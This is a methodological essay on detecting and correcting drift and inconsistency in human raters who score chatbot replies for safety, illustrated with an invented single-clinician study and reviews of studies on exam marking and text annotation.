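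The hidden checks on school answers offer a little indirect evidence on tiredness. Raters on the evening shift had an average error 0.012 points larger than those on the day shift, about 7% of the overall average error. The evening shift lasted 3.75 hours and the day shift 6.5, so hours spent scoring can't explain the difference. Evening raters may have arrived tired from other work, but raters chose their own shifts, and the evening group may have differed from day raters in other ways.

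### The influence of the previous text

A mediocre reply can look good after a terrible one and poor after an excellent one, which researchers call a contrast effect. In three experiments that Yeates and colleagues review, doctors who assessed trainees' consultations showed this effect, with a typical size of 0.6 standard deviations. In one of the experiments, contrast accounted for 24% of the variation in scores, compared with 18% for stable differences in severity between assessors. The assessors seemed unaware of the effect.

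The exam with embedded videos did not show a contrast effect. Videos averaged 19.5 points after stronger performances and 18.9 after weaker ones, a difference that was not significant and ran in the opposite direction. The preceding performances differed from the video by only three or four points on average, perhaps too little to affect the examiners. The examiners also had task-specific prompts and knew the correct diagnosis, while the doctors in the earlier experiments had to work it out themselves. A detailed rubric might therefore protect against contrast, although nobody has tested that directly here. Model answers alone may not be enough, because in an experiment by Hughes and Keeling (1984), cited by Park, the quality of the previous essay still affected scores when raters had model essays to refer to.

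Davis (2014) found small but significant correlations between successive scores among raters of a language test. Effects of this size add some noise to single scores, but they bias a comparison between chatbots only if the order of the replies is regular. Suppose that one chatbot's replies deserve an average of 5 and the other's an average of 4, and that the rater shifts each score away from the previous reply by a tenth of that reply's distance from the overall average of 4.5. The measured difference is then:

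| Order of replies | Measured difference (true difference 1.0) |
|---|---|
| The two chatbots alternate | 1.1 |
| One chatbot first, then the other | 0.9 |
| Random | 1.0 |

It makes sense for one clinician to rate both chatbots' replies to the same question, which is why alternation is tempting. The clinician can do this without seeing the two replies side by side if other replies come between them in a random order.

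### A changing idea of the rubric

Some drift happens because raters learn. Calibration on 20 practice replies can't prepare a clinician for everything in the next 900, and unfamiliar replies raise questions that the rubric doesn't cover. *Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar et al., 2024) describes this as "criteria drift" among people who grade language model output. They need criteria before they can grade, but they learn from grading what their criteria should have been. The study was small, and its participants were practitioners developing their own criteria, so they were freer to change them than a clinician with a fixed rubric would be.

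Raters' attention can shift even when the rubric stays the same. Davis asked raters what they noticed while scoring, and after training they commented more on how speakers developed a topic, probably because the training covered how to judge it. Other experiences, such as reading several replies in a row with the same fault, might shift a clinician's attention similarly.

In the invented study, suppose that after 400 replies the clinician notices that one common phrase, "ask your pharmacist if you are worried", often appears in place of a specific warning about a dangerous drug combination. The clinician had been passing these replies but now starts to flag them. If the change affects 4% of replies, the clinician flags 11% of the first 400 and 15% of the remaining 600. The published rate of unsafe advice would be 13.4%, which is not the rate under either the old standard or the new one.

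The new standard may well be better than the old one, so the clinician shouldn't be told to ignore what they have learned. They should report the problem so that the team can handle it like any other new ruling. They can only do this if they notice that their standard has changed.

### Evidence from people who label text

Labelling text is more like rating machine-generated text than marking exams is, although the labellers are usually crowdworkers. Beck (2025), in *Improving Annotation Quality*, reports a study in which people labelled whether statements were hateful or offensive. The more statements they had already labelled, the less likely they were to apply either label. The effect was significant but small.

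Unlike the medical examiners, who became stricter, the annotators became more lenient, perhaps because they got used to offensive language or tired of looking for it. A clinician who has read 50 replies that fail to recommend seeing a doctor might similarly stop noticing the omission. Beck also found that people labelled differently when the questions appeared on one screen instead of two, so redesigning the rating form halfway through a study can also shift the ratings.

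In *Consistency is Key*, Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues (2025) had sixteen crowdworkers label 200 texts twice, two weeks apart. The texts came from four tasks, such as deciding whether a message was offensive or whether one sentence followed from another. On average, the workers gave a text the same label both times in 74.2% of cases, and no one exceeded 81.5%. A 2023 hate-speech study by Abercrombie and colleagues found nearly the same rate, 74.5%.

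Different raters agreed on a label 66.7% of the time. Raters contradicted their own earlier labels about three-quarters as often as they contradicted someone else's. Much of the apparent disagreement between two raters may therefore be inconsistency within each of them, which discussion is unlikely to remove.

These rates are probably higher than a clinician with a good rubric would produce. Abercrombie and colleagues chose texts on which earlier annotators had disagreed, and some of the crowdworkers may have been inattentive. Only 16 of the original 30 completed both rounds. But hardly any studies measure how well their raters agree with themselves, so few can be compared with this one. Abercrombie and colleagues searched more than 80,000 papers on language processing and found only 56 that reported such a measure.

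Raters can be inconsistent without drifting. Suppose each person has a usual answer for every message, offensive or not, and departs from it at random 15% of the time. They will give the same label twice in 0.85² + 0.15² = 74.5% of cases, even though their standard hasn't changed. Abercrombie and colleagues found almost the same rate, 74.4%, for offensive language. Drift would move most changes in one direction. If a clinician changes ten verdicts, five each way, that looks like noise, but if nine of the ten go from "unsafe" to "not unsafe", that would suggest growing leniency.

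Abercrombie and colleagues cite two studies that tested different gaps between the first and second labelling, one from a few minutes to a few days and the other from a week to a month. In both, people were less consistent after longer gaps. Random noise alone would make them equally consistent after any gap, so the decline could mean that they gradually forgot their earlier answers, that their judgments slowly drifted, or both.

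### When one system comes last

Drift harms a comparison most when it coincides with a change of system. This can easily happen because researchers often rate one chatbot's replies, then add a newer chatbot a few weeks later.

Take the two chatbots from before, with truly unsafe rates of 5% and 15%, and a clinician who starts out catching 80% of unsafe replies and clearing 97% of safe ones. The clinician rates all of the safer chatbot's replies first. Then their standard tightens, so that they clear only 92% of safe replies while still catching 80% of unsafe ones. That is one extra false alarm for every 20 safe replies, which the clinician may never notice. By the formula for errors in yes-or-no codes, the riskier chatbot's observed rate is now

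0.80 × 15% + 0.08 × 85% = 18.8%

compared with 14.6% if the clinician had not changed. The safer chatbot's rate is still 6.9%, so the observed gap grows from 7.7 percentage points to about 12. In random order, half of each chatbot's replies fall before the change and half after it, and the gap stays near 7.5 points.

The outcome depends on which chatbot comes last and on the direction of the drift:

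| Change halfway through | Riskier chatbot last | Safer chatbot last | Random order |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.7 | 7.7 | 7.7 |
| Stricter: clears 92% of safe replies, not 97% | 12.0 | 3.0 | 7.5 |
| More lenient: catches 65% of unsafe replies, not 80% | 5.5 | 8.5 | 7.0 |

The true gap is 10 points in every case. If the clinician becomes stricter during the task, the same two chatbots can appear to differ by 12 points or by 3, depending only on the order in which they were rated. A reader could not detect this from the final codes, because a rate of 18.8% could equally come from a chatbot that really is that much worse.

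Correcting for known error rates doesn't help if researchers measured those rates at the start of the task. The correction then raises the observed 18.8% to 20.5%. The safer chatbot's corrected rate is 5%, so the gap becomes 15.5 points, which is further from the true gap than the uncorrected 12 points.

A gradual change distorts the results less than a sudden one. If the clinician's clearing rate falls steadily from 97% to 92% over all 1,000 replies, the measured gap is 9.7 points when the riskier chatbot's replies are rated last and 5.2 points when the safer one's are. The 9.7 is close to the true gap only by chance, because drift widened the gap about as much as the clinician's ordinary errors narrowed it.

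Random order works because it gives both chatbots nearly the same mixture of early and late ratings. By chance, one chatbot will have slightly more replies rated late, but with 500 replies from each, the imbalance would typically change the gap by less than 0.2 points. Random order doesn't correct the rates themselves. After the clinician becomes stricter, the safer chatbot's observed rate is 9.2% and the riskier one's is 16.7%, both higher than without drift. Random order is also impossible when the second chatbot doesn't exist until the first has been rated. The clinician would then have to rate some of the first chatbot's replies again, mixed in with the new ones.

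## Checking and correcting a rater who works alone

Rating the replies in random order stops drift from favouring one chatbot, but it doesn't prevent or measure drift. To learn whether the clinician in the invented study still applies the first day's standard in the second week, the researchers have to plan checks before the clinician starts rating the 900 replies.

One check costs nothing. In random order, each half of the task should contain about the same share of unsafe replies, so the clinician's flag rate should stay level. With 450 replies in each half and a rate near 11%, the difference between the halves has a standard error of about 2 percentage points. A rise from 11% to 17% would stand out, but a rise to 13% would not. Finding smaller changes, or learning whether the first standard was right, takes texts that have more than one score:

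| Check | What goes in | What researchers compute | What it finds | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spread-out second ratings | Random replies from every stage, scored separately by a second clinician | Agreement and average difference at each stage | Raters moving apart | Shared drift |
| Reference items | Replies with scores that experts fixed beforehand | Share matched, and direction of errors | Movement away from the experts' standard, even if shared | Faults that the items don't contain |
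| Hidden repeats | Replies the clinician has already scored | Share unchanged, and direction of changes | Inconsistency and changes of standard | Mistakes the clinician repeats |
| Early replies rescored at the end | A random sample from the first days | Average change | Total change from start to finish | When it happened, and changes that reversed |

### Second ratings throughout the task

*Best Practices for Constructed-Response Scoring* (2021), from the large US testing organization ETS, recommends a second rating for a random share of responses whenever the design doesn't already require one. NAEP, the US national school assessment, has a second scorer rate 5% of responses in its large state samples and 25% in its smaller national ones.

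In the invented study, a second clinician would need about six hours to rate 10% of the 900 replies, or 90 replies. At the earlier disagreement rate of 6%, the two clinicians would disagree on only five or six. If the rate doubled halfway through, they would be expected to disagree on about three replies in the first half and five in the second, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Daily kappas would be meaningless. The direction of the disagreements is more informative, because the same clinician would be unlikely to be the one flagging the reply in six disagreements in a row unless the two had different thresholds.

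The second clinician can drift too. If both work through the replies in the same order over the same two weeks, a growing gap between their scores doesn't show which of them has drifted, and if both drift the same way, no gap appears. The second clinician could instead score all 90 replies at the end, in a new random order. Any drift in the second clinician's scores would then be unrelated to when the first clinician rated each reply, so a trend in the gap would suggest that the first clinician had drifted. But the researchers would find the problem only after the work was finished.

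### Reference items

Exam boards in England call reference items "seeds". *How GCSE and A Level marking works* explains that senior examiners agree on marks for a selection of students' answers before marking starts, and the boards mix these answers into the real work without the examiner's knowledge. In one of ETS's case studies, about every 20th response was a reference item. In another, where human scoring was intermittent and the organization wanted closer monitoring, it was every 10th.

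Reference items can expose shared drift, which second ratings cannot, because their expert scores stay fixed. But a short study has room for only a few. Adding one for every 20 replies would give the clinician 45 more items to rate. Suppose that 22 of these are unsafe, 11 in each half. If the clinician caught 80% of unsafe replies in the first half and 65% in the second, the expected number of misses would rise from about two to about four. A collapse in accuracy would show up in the reference items, but a change of this size could easily go unnoticed.

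The fixed scores can also be wrong. In one case study, ETS reviewed any reference item on which fewer than 60% of raters matched the fixed score exactly, or at least 3% were far off. An expert then decided whether the score, the item or neither was at fault. With only one rater, researchers don't have these statistics, so they can't easily tell a bad item from a bad rating. At least two experts should therefore score each item separately beforehand, and researchers should leave out any item on which the experts differ for no clear reason.

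Some items have a known correct answer. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), people compared pairs of responses from language models, and a few pairs contained the same response twice. Such items catch raters who have stopped reading, but they don't test judgement on difficult cases.

### Hidden repeats

Zamaraeva, Gude and colleagues (2026) used hidden repeats to measure drift in *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this*, a study of the phrase "rather than" in research papers. Two authors labelled 1,000 uses of the phrase as annoying or legitimate, without knowing which papers they came from. The uses came in two batches, and in each batch 40 early uses reappeared later under new identifiers.

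These repeats could show changes in how the annotators labelled within a batch but not between batches, which they labelled on different days. One annotator reported that reading so many examples had made them more observant. Zamaraeva and colleagues therefore recalculated the results that depended on the labels for each batch separately. A study that adds a second chatbot later needs the rater to relabel some of the first chatbot's replies, mixed in among the second's.

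The direction of the changes matters as much as their number. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* also repeated some pairs after a long delay, with the two responses in reverse order. Ratings changed by an average of 0.21 to 0.33 points in absolute terms on a five-point scale. Absolute changes don't include direction, so they can't be used to distinguish noise from drift.

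A clinician may also remember a striking reply and repeat the earlier score from memory, so the interval should be long and most of the repeated replies should be ordinary ones. Comparing the two scores also won't reveal an error the clinician makes both times, such as overlooking a dangerous dose.

### Rescoring 40 early replies

Suppose now that the clinician scores replies from 1 (harmless) to 5 (dangerous). The researchers draw 40 replies at random from the first two days, mix them into the last two, and subtract each old score from the new one. On average the new scores are 0.25 points higher, and the differences have a standard deviation of 0.8. The standard error of the average change is

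0.8 / √40 = 0.13

The change is 1.98 standard errors from zero, just short of the 2.02 that the usual test requires with 40 pairs. The 95% interval runs from about −0.01 to 0.51, so the clinician may not have changed or may have become stricter by about half a point.

To have an 80% chance of a significant result, the true shift has to be about 2.8 standard errors, which is 1.96 for significance plus 0.84 for the 80%. Here that is 2.8 × 0.13, or about 0.35 points. If the clinician's true shift is 0.25, the check will find it only about half the time. Rescoring more replies helps slowly:

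| Replies rescored | Smallest shift with an 80% chance of detection | Clinician's time |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.50 points | 1.3 hours |
| 40 | 0.35 points | 2.7 hours |
| 80 | 0.25 points | 5.3 hours |
| 160 | 0.18 points | about 11 hours |

A non-significant result from 40 replies is therefore weak evidence of stability. The interval is more useful, because the researchers can compare it with the difference between the chatbots' averages. A shift of half a point wouldn't reverse the order if the averages differ by 1.5 points, but it could if they differ by 0.3.

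An average also hides changes that cancel out, such as a growing preference for the middle of the scale. Researchers should therefore look at the changes separately for each original score, although this requires care.

### How the choice of texts can imitate drift

Testing programmes that reuse a question often have current raters rescore answers from an earlier test, a procedure called trend scoring. Donoghue and Sgammato (2025), in *Using Ordinal Rescore Measures to Monitor Rater Drift*, show that the result can depend on which answers the programme selects for rescoring.

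A yes-or-no version of the invented study shows why. Suppose that the clinician's standard hasn't changed, but that some of the scores were slips. On a second look, the clinician flags again 8 of every 11 replies flagged the first time, and also flags 3 of every 89 passed the first time. The overall rate is 11% both times. But the researchers might want more unsafe replies in the check, and rescore equal numbers of each kind:

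| Replies rescored | Flagged the first time | Flagged on rescoring |
|---|---|---|
| 11 flagged and 89 passed, as in the whole task | 11 | 11 |
| 50 flagged and 50 passed | 50 | 38 |

The clinician hasn't changed in the second row, although the result looks like a marked shift towards leniency and would be significant on an ordinary test. Some of the original flags were slips that the clinician corrects on a second look, and choosing more flagged replies brings in more of these slips than missed flags. The same selection can also hide real drift. If the clinician had become stricter, the extra new flags could offset the corrected slips and keep the total at 50.

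Donoghue and Sgammato simulated 78,750 combinations of conditions, 1,000 times each. Ordinary tests raised far too many false alarms when the sample had equal numbers from every score level, but worked properly when the sample matched the original distribution of scores. A mixture of the two designs gave intermediate results. Programmes still have a good reason to take extra texts from rare score levels, because they need enough examples to find out what raters are getting wrong. NAEP uses a mixed design partly for this purpose.

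The solution is to compare like with like:

1. Take the texts that received a particular score the first time.
2. Find the second scores that such texts received during the original scoring, when no drift had yet occurred.
3. Compare these with the scores that texts from the same level receive on the later occasion.
4. Repeat this for every level and combine the results, giving common levels more weight.

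If 73% of flagged replies keep their flag whether the second look is early or late, the drop from 50 to 38 isn't drift. In the simulations, this method raised false alarms about 2% of the time under all three designs, below the 5% the tests allowed. It detected large shifts well, but with 50 texts it often missed moderate ones. The simulated scores were fairly symmetrical, unlike ratings of a rare fault.

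A single-rater study can use the method if the clinician rates some replies twice within the first day or two. Another clinician's early scores would make a poor baseline, because any later difference could come from disagreement between the two clinicians or from a change in how one of them rates.

ETS's rule in the case study on trend scoring lacks this baseline. For example, it flags a question if answers originally rated 2 average above 2.25 or below 1.75 when rescored. At the ends of the scale, scores can move only inwards. If 30% of answers rated 1 get a 2 whenever they are rescored, their new average is 1.3, and the rule flags the question even though the raters haven't changed.

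The problem also arises outside exams. Donoghue, McClellan and Hess (2022) note in *Investigating Constructed-Response Scoring Over Time* that it occurs whenever one group of raters or a scoring engine scores a set of texts and another group evaluates a selection of them. They found it also distorts simple agreement rates. Reweighting the sample to match the original distribution corrects the expected result, but the usual margins of error may still be wrong.

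### Models that estimate severity

Instead of testing for drift, researchers can estimate it with a statistical model. The many-facet Rasch model treats each score as the outcome of a contest between the quality of a text and everything that makes a high score harder to get:

log-odds of score *k* over score *k* − 1 = quality of the text − difficulty of the criterion − severity of the rater − threshold for *k*

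Suppose a text has a quality of 1, and the difficulty and threshold are both zero. A strict rater with a severity of 0.5 has log-odds of 0.5, or a 62% chance, of choosing the higher of the two scores, while a lenient rater with a severity of −0.5 has log-odds of 1.5, or an 82% chance. Fitting the model means finding the qualities and severities that best explain the observed scores.

The model can separate a rater's severity from the quality of the texts only if raters score some of the same texts. When two raters score the same texts and one usually gives lower scores, the model attributes the difference to severity. If they never share a text, a low average could mean a strict rater or poor texts. To measure drift, the model treats the same clinician in week one and week two as two raters, and hidden repeats or reference items provide the overlap. Presenting texts in random order can partly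 replace this overlap if the researchers assume that the average quality is the same in both weeks.

Uto (2022), in *A Bayesian many-facet Rasch model with Markov modeling for rater severity drift*, models each day's severity as the previous day's plus a random change, and estimates the typical size of these changes for each rater. This suits gradual drift, because scores from neighbouring days can help estimate severity on a day with few scores.

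Uto tested the model on essays by 134 students, which ten ordinary raters scored over four days. Five more raters followed instructions to score abnormally. For example, one grew stricter each day and another grew more lenient. The model recovered these patterns. It estimated the size of the daily changes in a rater's standard at 0.67 for the rater who grew stricter, 0.33 for the one who grew more lenient, and about 0.1 for the steadiest raters. The estimate for one of the ordinary raters was 0.37, about the same as for the rater who grew more lenient on purpose.

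In simulations with two raters per text, linking the days reduced the typical error in the severity estimates from 0.40 to 0.28. But estimates of the texts' quality were less accurate with fewer raters per text. The typical error was about 0.32 when five or ten raters scored every text and 0.55 with two raters per text. Uto didn't test a design with mostly one rater per text. The model's estimates also depend on how much drift the analyst assumes beforehand. When Uto assumed very little, the model smoothed real changes away.

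Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish (2025), in *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation*, applied a many-facet model to ratings of AI output. Fifteen trained raters had scored news summaries from 19 sources, mostly language models, on four seven-point scales. Many summaries had only one rater, but most raters had scored all 19 summaries of each article they worked on, which linked the data across raters. On raw averages, T5 was the best language model. After adjustment for severity and for raters' use of the middle of the scale, two models trained on human feedback moved ahead of both T5 and the human-written summaries. Unusually strict raters had scored one of these two models.

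This shows that adjustment can change a ranking, but not that the new ranking is better, because nobody knows the summaries' true quality. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish call the work a proof of concept. They fit the model separately for each source because they could not estimate a joint version. Separate fits don't automatically share a zero point, which makes comparisons between sources less secure. Their model also gives each rater a fixed severity for each source, so it can't detect drift.

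### A language model as a second reader

A language model can score all 1,000 replies in an afternoon without fatigue, so it could serve as a fixed standard for detecting changes in the clinician's ratings. It doesn't have to be accurate, as long as its errors are unrelated to when the clinician rated each reply. If the model flags 5 percentage points more of the replies than the clinician did in the first week, but only 1 point more of those from the second, the clinician has probably become stricter.

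The researchers should score everything in one run with the same version of the model, because an update halfway through would look like drift in the clinician. Even then the model won't be perfectly constant, as *Rating Roulette* (2025) shows that language-model judges are inconsistent with themselves. ETS has long faced a similar problem with automated essay scoring, and *Monitoring of Scoring Using the e-rater Automated Scoring System and Human Raters* proposes ways to monitor both the human and the automated scores.

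Using a model to check the clinician for drift may help only a little when replies are in random order. Comparing the clinician's flag rates in the first and second halves has a standard error of 2.1 points. Subtracting the model's flags reduces that only if the model disagrees with the clinician on fewer than about 10% of replies. With 6% disagreement, the standard error falls to 1.6 points. A model is more useful when one chatbot's replies are rated last, because the clinician's flag rate alone can't separate drift from a worse chatbot. But the researchers would then have to check that the model is equally strict with both chatbots.

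Models can also flag individual texts for rechecking. In *WhoSaidIt* (2026), a model found labels that people had missed in batches of more than 10,000 annotations. *Datasheets Aren't Enough* (2025) describes a recheck of 100 human annotations, aided by a model's output, in which 26% were found to be wrong despite having passed human quality control. Reviewers may lean towards the model's answer, so *WhoSaidIt* shows them the model's label only after they have recorded their own.

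A recheck that looks for only one kind of mistake can bias the results. In *Towards Cross-lingual Values Judgment* (2026), five models reviewed texts that annotators had passed as appropriate, and a text went back to the annotators if at least four models flagged it. This method can find only missed faults. In the earlier example with 500 replies from each chatbot, the clinician flagged 34 of the safer chatbot's replies, of which 14 were false alarms, and missed 5 unsafe ones. A perfect search for missed faults would raise the number flagged from 34 to 39, further above the 25 that are truly unsafe. The recheck should include flagged replies as well.

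High agreement between a model and a human doesn't prove that either is accurate. In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026), a model agreed with three expert annotators 95.7% of the time, while the experts agreed with each other 92.6% of the time. We would expect roughly these figures if each expert made independent slips on 4% of decisions and the model made none. We would also expect them if the model and the experts shared a mistaken reading of the rubric and the experts occasionally departed from it. Models can also agree with one another for poor reasons. *Beyond frequency measures* (2026) reports an average kappa between three models of 0.40 in one comparison and 0.48 in another, against 0.31 between human annotators, but still concludes that the models' labels are too unstable to replace human ones.

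Agreement may also be high on a coarse code and low on a fine one. *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* first used a language model as one of its two annotators, then replaced it with a person. After the change, kappa rose from 0.42 to 0.45 on the five-level scale and fell from 0.76 to 0.68 on the two-level version. The model had matched the human annotator well on whether a correction had occurred, but it did not distinguish the finer levels clearly. A model like this might help to monitor a yes-or-no code but be a poor guide to drift on a scale.

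None of these studies deliberately introduced drift into a human rater's scores to test whether a model would detect it. Until one does, if a model flags drift, that is a reason to have an expert look at the replies, but if it doesn't flag drift, that is only weak evidence that the clinician is scoring consistently.

### When a check fails

The clinician should stop rating while the researchers find the cause, but the stop can be limited to the affected criterion. Exam boards already work this way. According to WJEC's *Marking of examination scripts*, the Welsh board's examiners who mark one question badly must discuss the problem with a team leader before continuing with it, but can go on marking other questions. In the health study, the clinician might stop rating safety and continue rating tone.

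Comparing the checks helps to locate the fault. If hidden repeats and reference items both show the clinician becoming stricter, the clinician's standard has probably shifted. If only the second clinician's ratings diverge, that clinician's standard may have shifted instead. If the clinician misses the fixed score on the same reference item each time, that score may be wrong.

The researchers then look for the first affected block. Suppose the clinician rates the 900 replies in ten blocks of 90, and the checks look normal up to block 4 but fail in block 7. The researchers could rescore samples from blocks 5 and 6, but they would need 40 or more replies from each block to detect a small or moderate shift. It is safer to treat everything after the last good block as affected and rescore all 270 replies in blocks 5 to 7, which takes about 18 hours. When possible, NCES, the agency responsible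 for NAEP, leaves days open in its scoring schedule for rescoring.

Whoever rescores the texts should not see the old scores. In *MQM Re-Annotation* (2025), raters reviewed error marks on machine translations, including false ones the researchers had planted. On average, raters removed most of the false marks, but a minority often left them in place.

Adjusting the scores statistically takes less work, but it is valid only if the shift is about the same for every text. Suppose one chatbot averaged 3.00 early on, another averaged 3.40 late, and rescoring 40 replies showed that the clinician's scores had shifted upward by 0.25. The corrected difference is 0.15. But the correction has a standard error of 0.13, and rating more new replies doesn't reduce it, because the same correction applies to the whole late block. Even with no other source of error, the 95% interval for the difference runs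 from about −0.10 to 0.40.

Correcting scores only when a check is significant also makes the corrections too large on average. If the true shift is 0.25 points, a check of 40 replies reaches significance only when the measured shift is at least slightly larger. The significant results average about 0.35, so the corrections would be about 0.10 points too large. For yes-or-no codes, the researchers can't subtract the shift and would need new estimates of the clinician's error rates from the affected period. If the clinician has changed their mind about one kind of fault, such as missing drug warnings, the best repair is to settle the rule and rescore every reply it applies to, including the early ones.

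Before returning to work, the clinician should retrain on the specific problem and pass a test on fresh replies. The researchers should keep the old scores next to the new ones. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) recommends keeping such a record, with a reason for each change, when the right label is uncertain.

Correcting only the replies that a second clinician happened to check leaves similar errors in the rest. Measurement Inc. illustrates this with two students, Casey and Leila, who write answers of similar quality. Casey's answer is among the 20% that two raters score. They give it 0 and 1, and a supervisor settles on 1. Leila's answer has only one rater, who gives it 0, and nobody looks at it again. In the invented study, the second clinician would check 90 replies and disagree on five or six, which the team could then correct.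 About 49 of the other 810 replies would have produced the same kind of disagreement, but those scores would stand.

If the 90 replies are a random sample, the extra care is spread about equally across both chatbots and hardly affects the comparison. That chatbot's scores will contain fewer errors than the other's if most of the replies come from one chatbot. Measurement Inc. suggests either scoring every response twice and resolving any differences, or adjusting all the scores with a model. It also allows programmes to discard clearly mistaken scores among the double-scored responses and score those responses again, but mistakes in the other responses still go uncorrected. It is simpler to use the second clinician's scores only to estimate the error, and to apply any correction to all 900 replies.

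## Deciding whether one rater may continue, and reporting it

After the two clinicians in the invented study have scored the overlap sample, the researchers must decide whether one clinician may rate the other 900 replies alone. Methodologists disagree about how much evidence this decision requires, partly because they have different kinds of study in mind.

### The case for one expert, and its critics

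*Coding In-depth Semistructured Interviews* (Campbell, Quincy and colleagues, 2013) makes a detailed case for letting one expert finish. The researchers had 101 interviews with people at think tanks and government research units, and a codebook of 60 codes. The lead researcher knew the subject well, but the only other coder was an undergraduate assistant. The two worked through 11 transcripts, revising the codebook, until agreement levelled off at 54%. Negotiating their differences raised it to 96%. After that, the lead researcher coded all 101 transcripts alone for the codes that required knowledge of the subject, and the assistant handled simple ones such as the names of organizations.

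The 54% leaves out passages where neither coder used a code, so it is less alarming than it looks. The same calculation for the invented study gives 8 / 14, or 57%, even though raw agreement there is 94%.

Campbell and colleagues' inference from the 96% is the weaker part of the argument. They hold that high agreement after negotiation justifies using a single coder, provided that it is the person whose coding usually prevailed. The assistant had given way to the lead researcher in 69% of the disagreements they resolved. Campbell and colleagues calculate that the lead researcher's codes were correct 87% of the time and the assistant's 75%, but they count a code as correct if it survived the negotiation. If the assistant had always given way, the lead researcher's codes would have counted as correct almost every time, whether or not they were right.

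Campbell and colleagues recognize that the assistant may have deferred to the lead researcher. They discussed this with the assistant and concluded that it was not a serious problem, noting that the lead researcher also gave way in 31% of cases and that 9% of disagreements stayed unresolved. That is some evidence, but asking assistants whether they defer to their employer is a weak test. Having a second expert code a few transcripts separately would have been better, since Campbell and colleagues want to claim that equally knowledgeable coders would have agreed.

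Their method suits their purpose better than it would suit the health study. They used codes to find passages for the lead researcher to reread at length, and never meant to count the codes. But a published rate of unsafe advice depends directly on the codes.

Krippendorff takes the opposite view, that coders should be able to rely on the written instructions. The lead researcher writes them, and coders working independently apply them to the same material. If only the lead researcher can apply a code properly, the instructions are incomplete. Krippendorff's alpha estimates chance agreement from how often the coders used each code. Campbell and colleagues decline to use it, partly because they mistakenly think it assumes that all codes are equally likely. Their other objection, that alpha assumes equally qualified coders, is closer to their real disagreement with Krippendorff.

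By Campbell and colleagues' account, Krippendorff accepts double coding of only a sample when double coding everything costs too much, and he bases the required level of agreement on the consequences of a wrong conclusion, which may be more serious in medicine than in sociology. Hallgren also accepts double coding of a subset, but the agreement statistic must then describe a single rater's scores.

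McDonald and colleagues question whether every study needs an agreement figure. Among 251 qualitative papers from two conferences on how people use computers, only 32 reported one. McDonald and colleagues think measuring agreement is rarely appropriate when a researcher has spent years in a community and interprets it from that experience, or when codes are only a step towards a theory. Pressure to agree can also do harm by removing a minority's reading of the material. But they recommend measuring agreement when findings depend on counts, when researchers compare how common different things are, or when coders divide the material. Researchers who report that one chatbot gives unsafe advice twice as often as another clearly need to measure it.

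McDonald and colleagues also write that yes-or-no coding probably needs only one coder, and give the example of checking whether a paper mentions a particular term. Deciding whether a text is unsafe is also a yes-or-no question, but it takes far more judgement.

Their own study used single coding sensibly. Two of them sorted papers by whether qualitative methods were the main form of analysis. They agreed on all of the first 30 papers, reached a kappa of 0.85 on the next 70, and then divided the remaining 550 between them. With seven disagreements in 70, a rough 95% interval for that kappa is 0.74 to 0.95, so even the low end is respectable.

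### Three designs and what they cost

For the invented study, at about four minutes per reply, the choice looks like this:

| Design | Expert hours | Claims it can support |
|---|---|---|
| Both clinicians score all 1,000 replies | 133 | Comparisons, rates and verdicts on single replies |
| One clinician continues, with hidden checks | 93 | Comparisons, and rates with a margin for the clinician's error |
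| One clinician continues, with no further checks | 73 | Comparisons, if the order is random and the difference is large |

The checks in the second design add about 20 hours. Second ratings of 90 replies take six hours, rating 45 reference items takes nine because two experts and the clinician each rate them all, and rescoring 80 early replies takes five.

Scoring everything twice shows how well the clinicians agree on each chatbot at every stage, but it doesn't show mistakes they share, so a study with this design still benefits from reference items. The 133 hours don't include the time needed to settle about 60 disagreements.

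Using the 20 hours of checks to rate about 300 more replies instead would narrow the margin of error by about an eighth. That is reasonable if the researchers care only about which chatbot is worse and the replies are rated in random order, because drift then hardly affects the difference between the chatbots. It is a mistake if they intend to publish the rates themselves, because extra replies don't correct for a clinician who is too strict or too lenient.

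### Conditions for continuing alone

The evidence from the earlier sections supports six conditions, some much more firmly than others:

| Condition | What supports it |
|---|---|
| The raters scored fresh texts separately after the last change to the rubric | Experiments on discussion; reasoning about fresh texts |
| The low end of the agreement interval is good enough for each important category and each system | Simulations and arithmetic |
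| The remaining texts are of the same kind as the overlap sample | Reasoning about sampling |
| The rater doesn't know which system wrote a text, and sees the texts in random order | Experiments and arithmetic for random order; mostly reasoning for hidden names |
| Checks continue, and the rater can't tell which texts they involve | Experiments with observers of behaviour; studies of exam marking |
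| The conclusion would survive the error that the checks reveal | Arithmetic |

None of those experiments involved experts rating machine-generated text, so they don't show how often a clinician reading chatbot replies becomes less careful or starts applying a different standard. The evidence for hiding system names is the weakest, since the small 1973 comparison of informed and uninformed observers found no large bias towards the expected result. Still, hiding the names takes almost no effort, and raters may well have opinions about famous chatbots.

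*The As-If Machine*, with its frozen codebook, meets the first condition. Kappa was 0.83 (interval 0.74 to 0.90) across all 200 responses that the two raters coded. The interval was much wider on the half drawn purely at random, where each rater found only 9 to 13 positive cases.

The second condition applies to each category separately because agreement can vary widely within one rubric. In *I Wrote, I Paused, I Rewrote* (2026), two research assistants independently applied 14 yes-or-no codes to 43 students' comments on AI feedback. The median kappa was 0.77, but individual codes ranged from 0.45 to 1.00. A team with similar results could let one person finish the codes with high agreement and have two people score the rest throughout.

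For a rare category, the raters may need a sample with extra examples for the second condition to be meaningful. *Frame Entrepreneurs in an AI Agent Community* (2026) studied posts by AI agents, with two language models as the coders. Only 5.7% of posts made a strong claim about the agents' shared identity, so a random sample of 100 would have contained about six. The study therefore drew half its sample from posts that the first model had coded as strong claims. Kappa on this sample was still only 0.37, which the study treats as a real limit on its findings.

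### Whether the comparison of chatbots passes

In the invented study, kappa is 0.69, and the more careful interval calculated earlier runs from 0.42 to 0.86. Whether 0.42 is good enough depends on how large a difference the researchers want to detect. If the two clinicians' mistakes are unrelated and equally common for both chatbots, a comparison needs about 1 / kappa times as many replies as it would with an error-free rater. At a kappa of 0.42, rating 500 replies from each chatbot gives about as much information as rating 210 without error. That would usually be enough to distinguish a true rate of 5% from 15%, but often too few to distinguish 5% from 9%.

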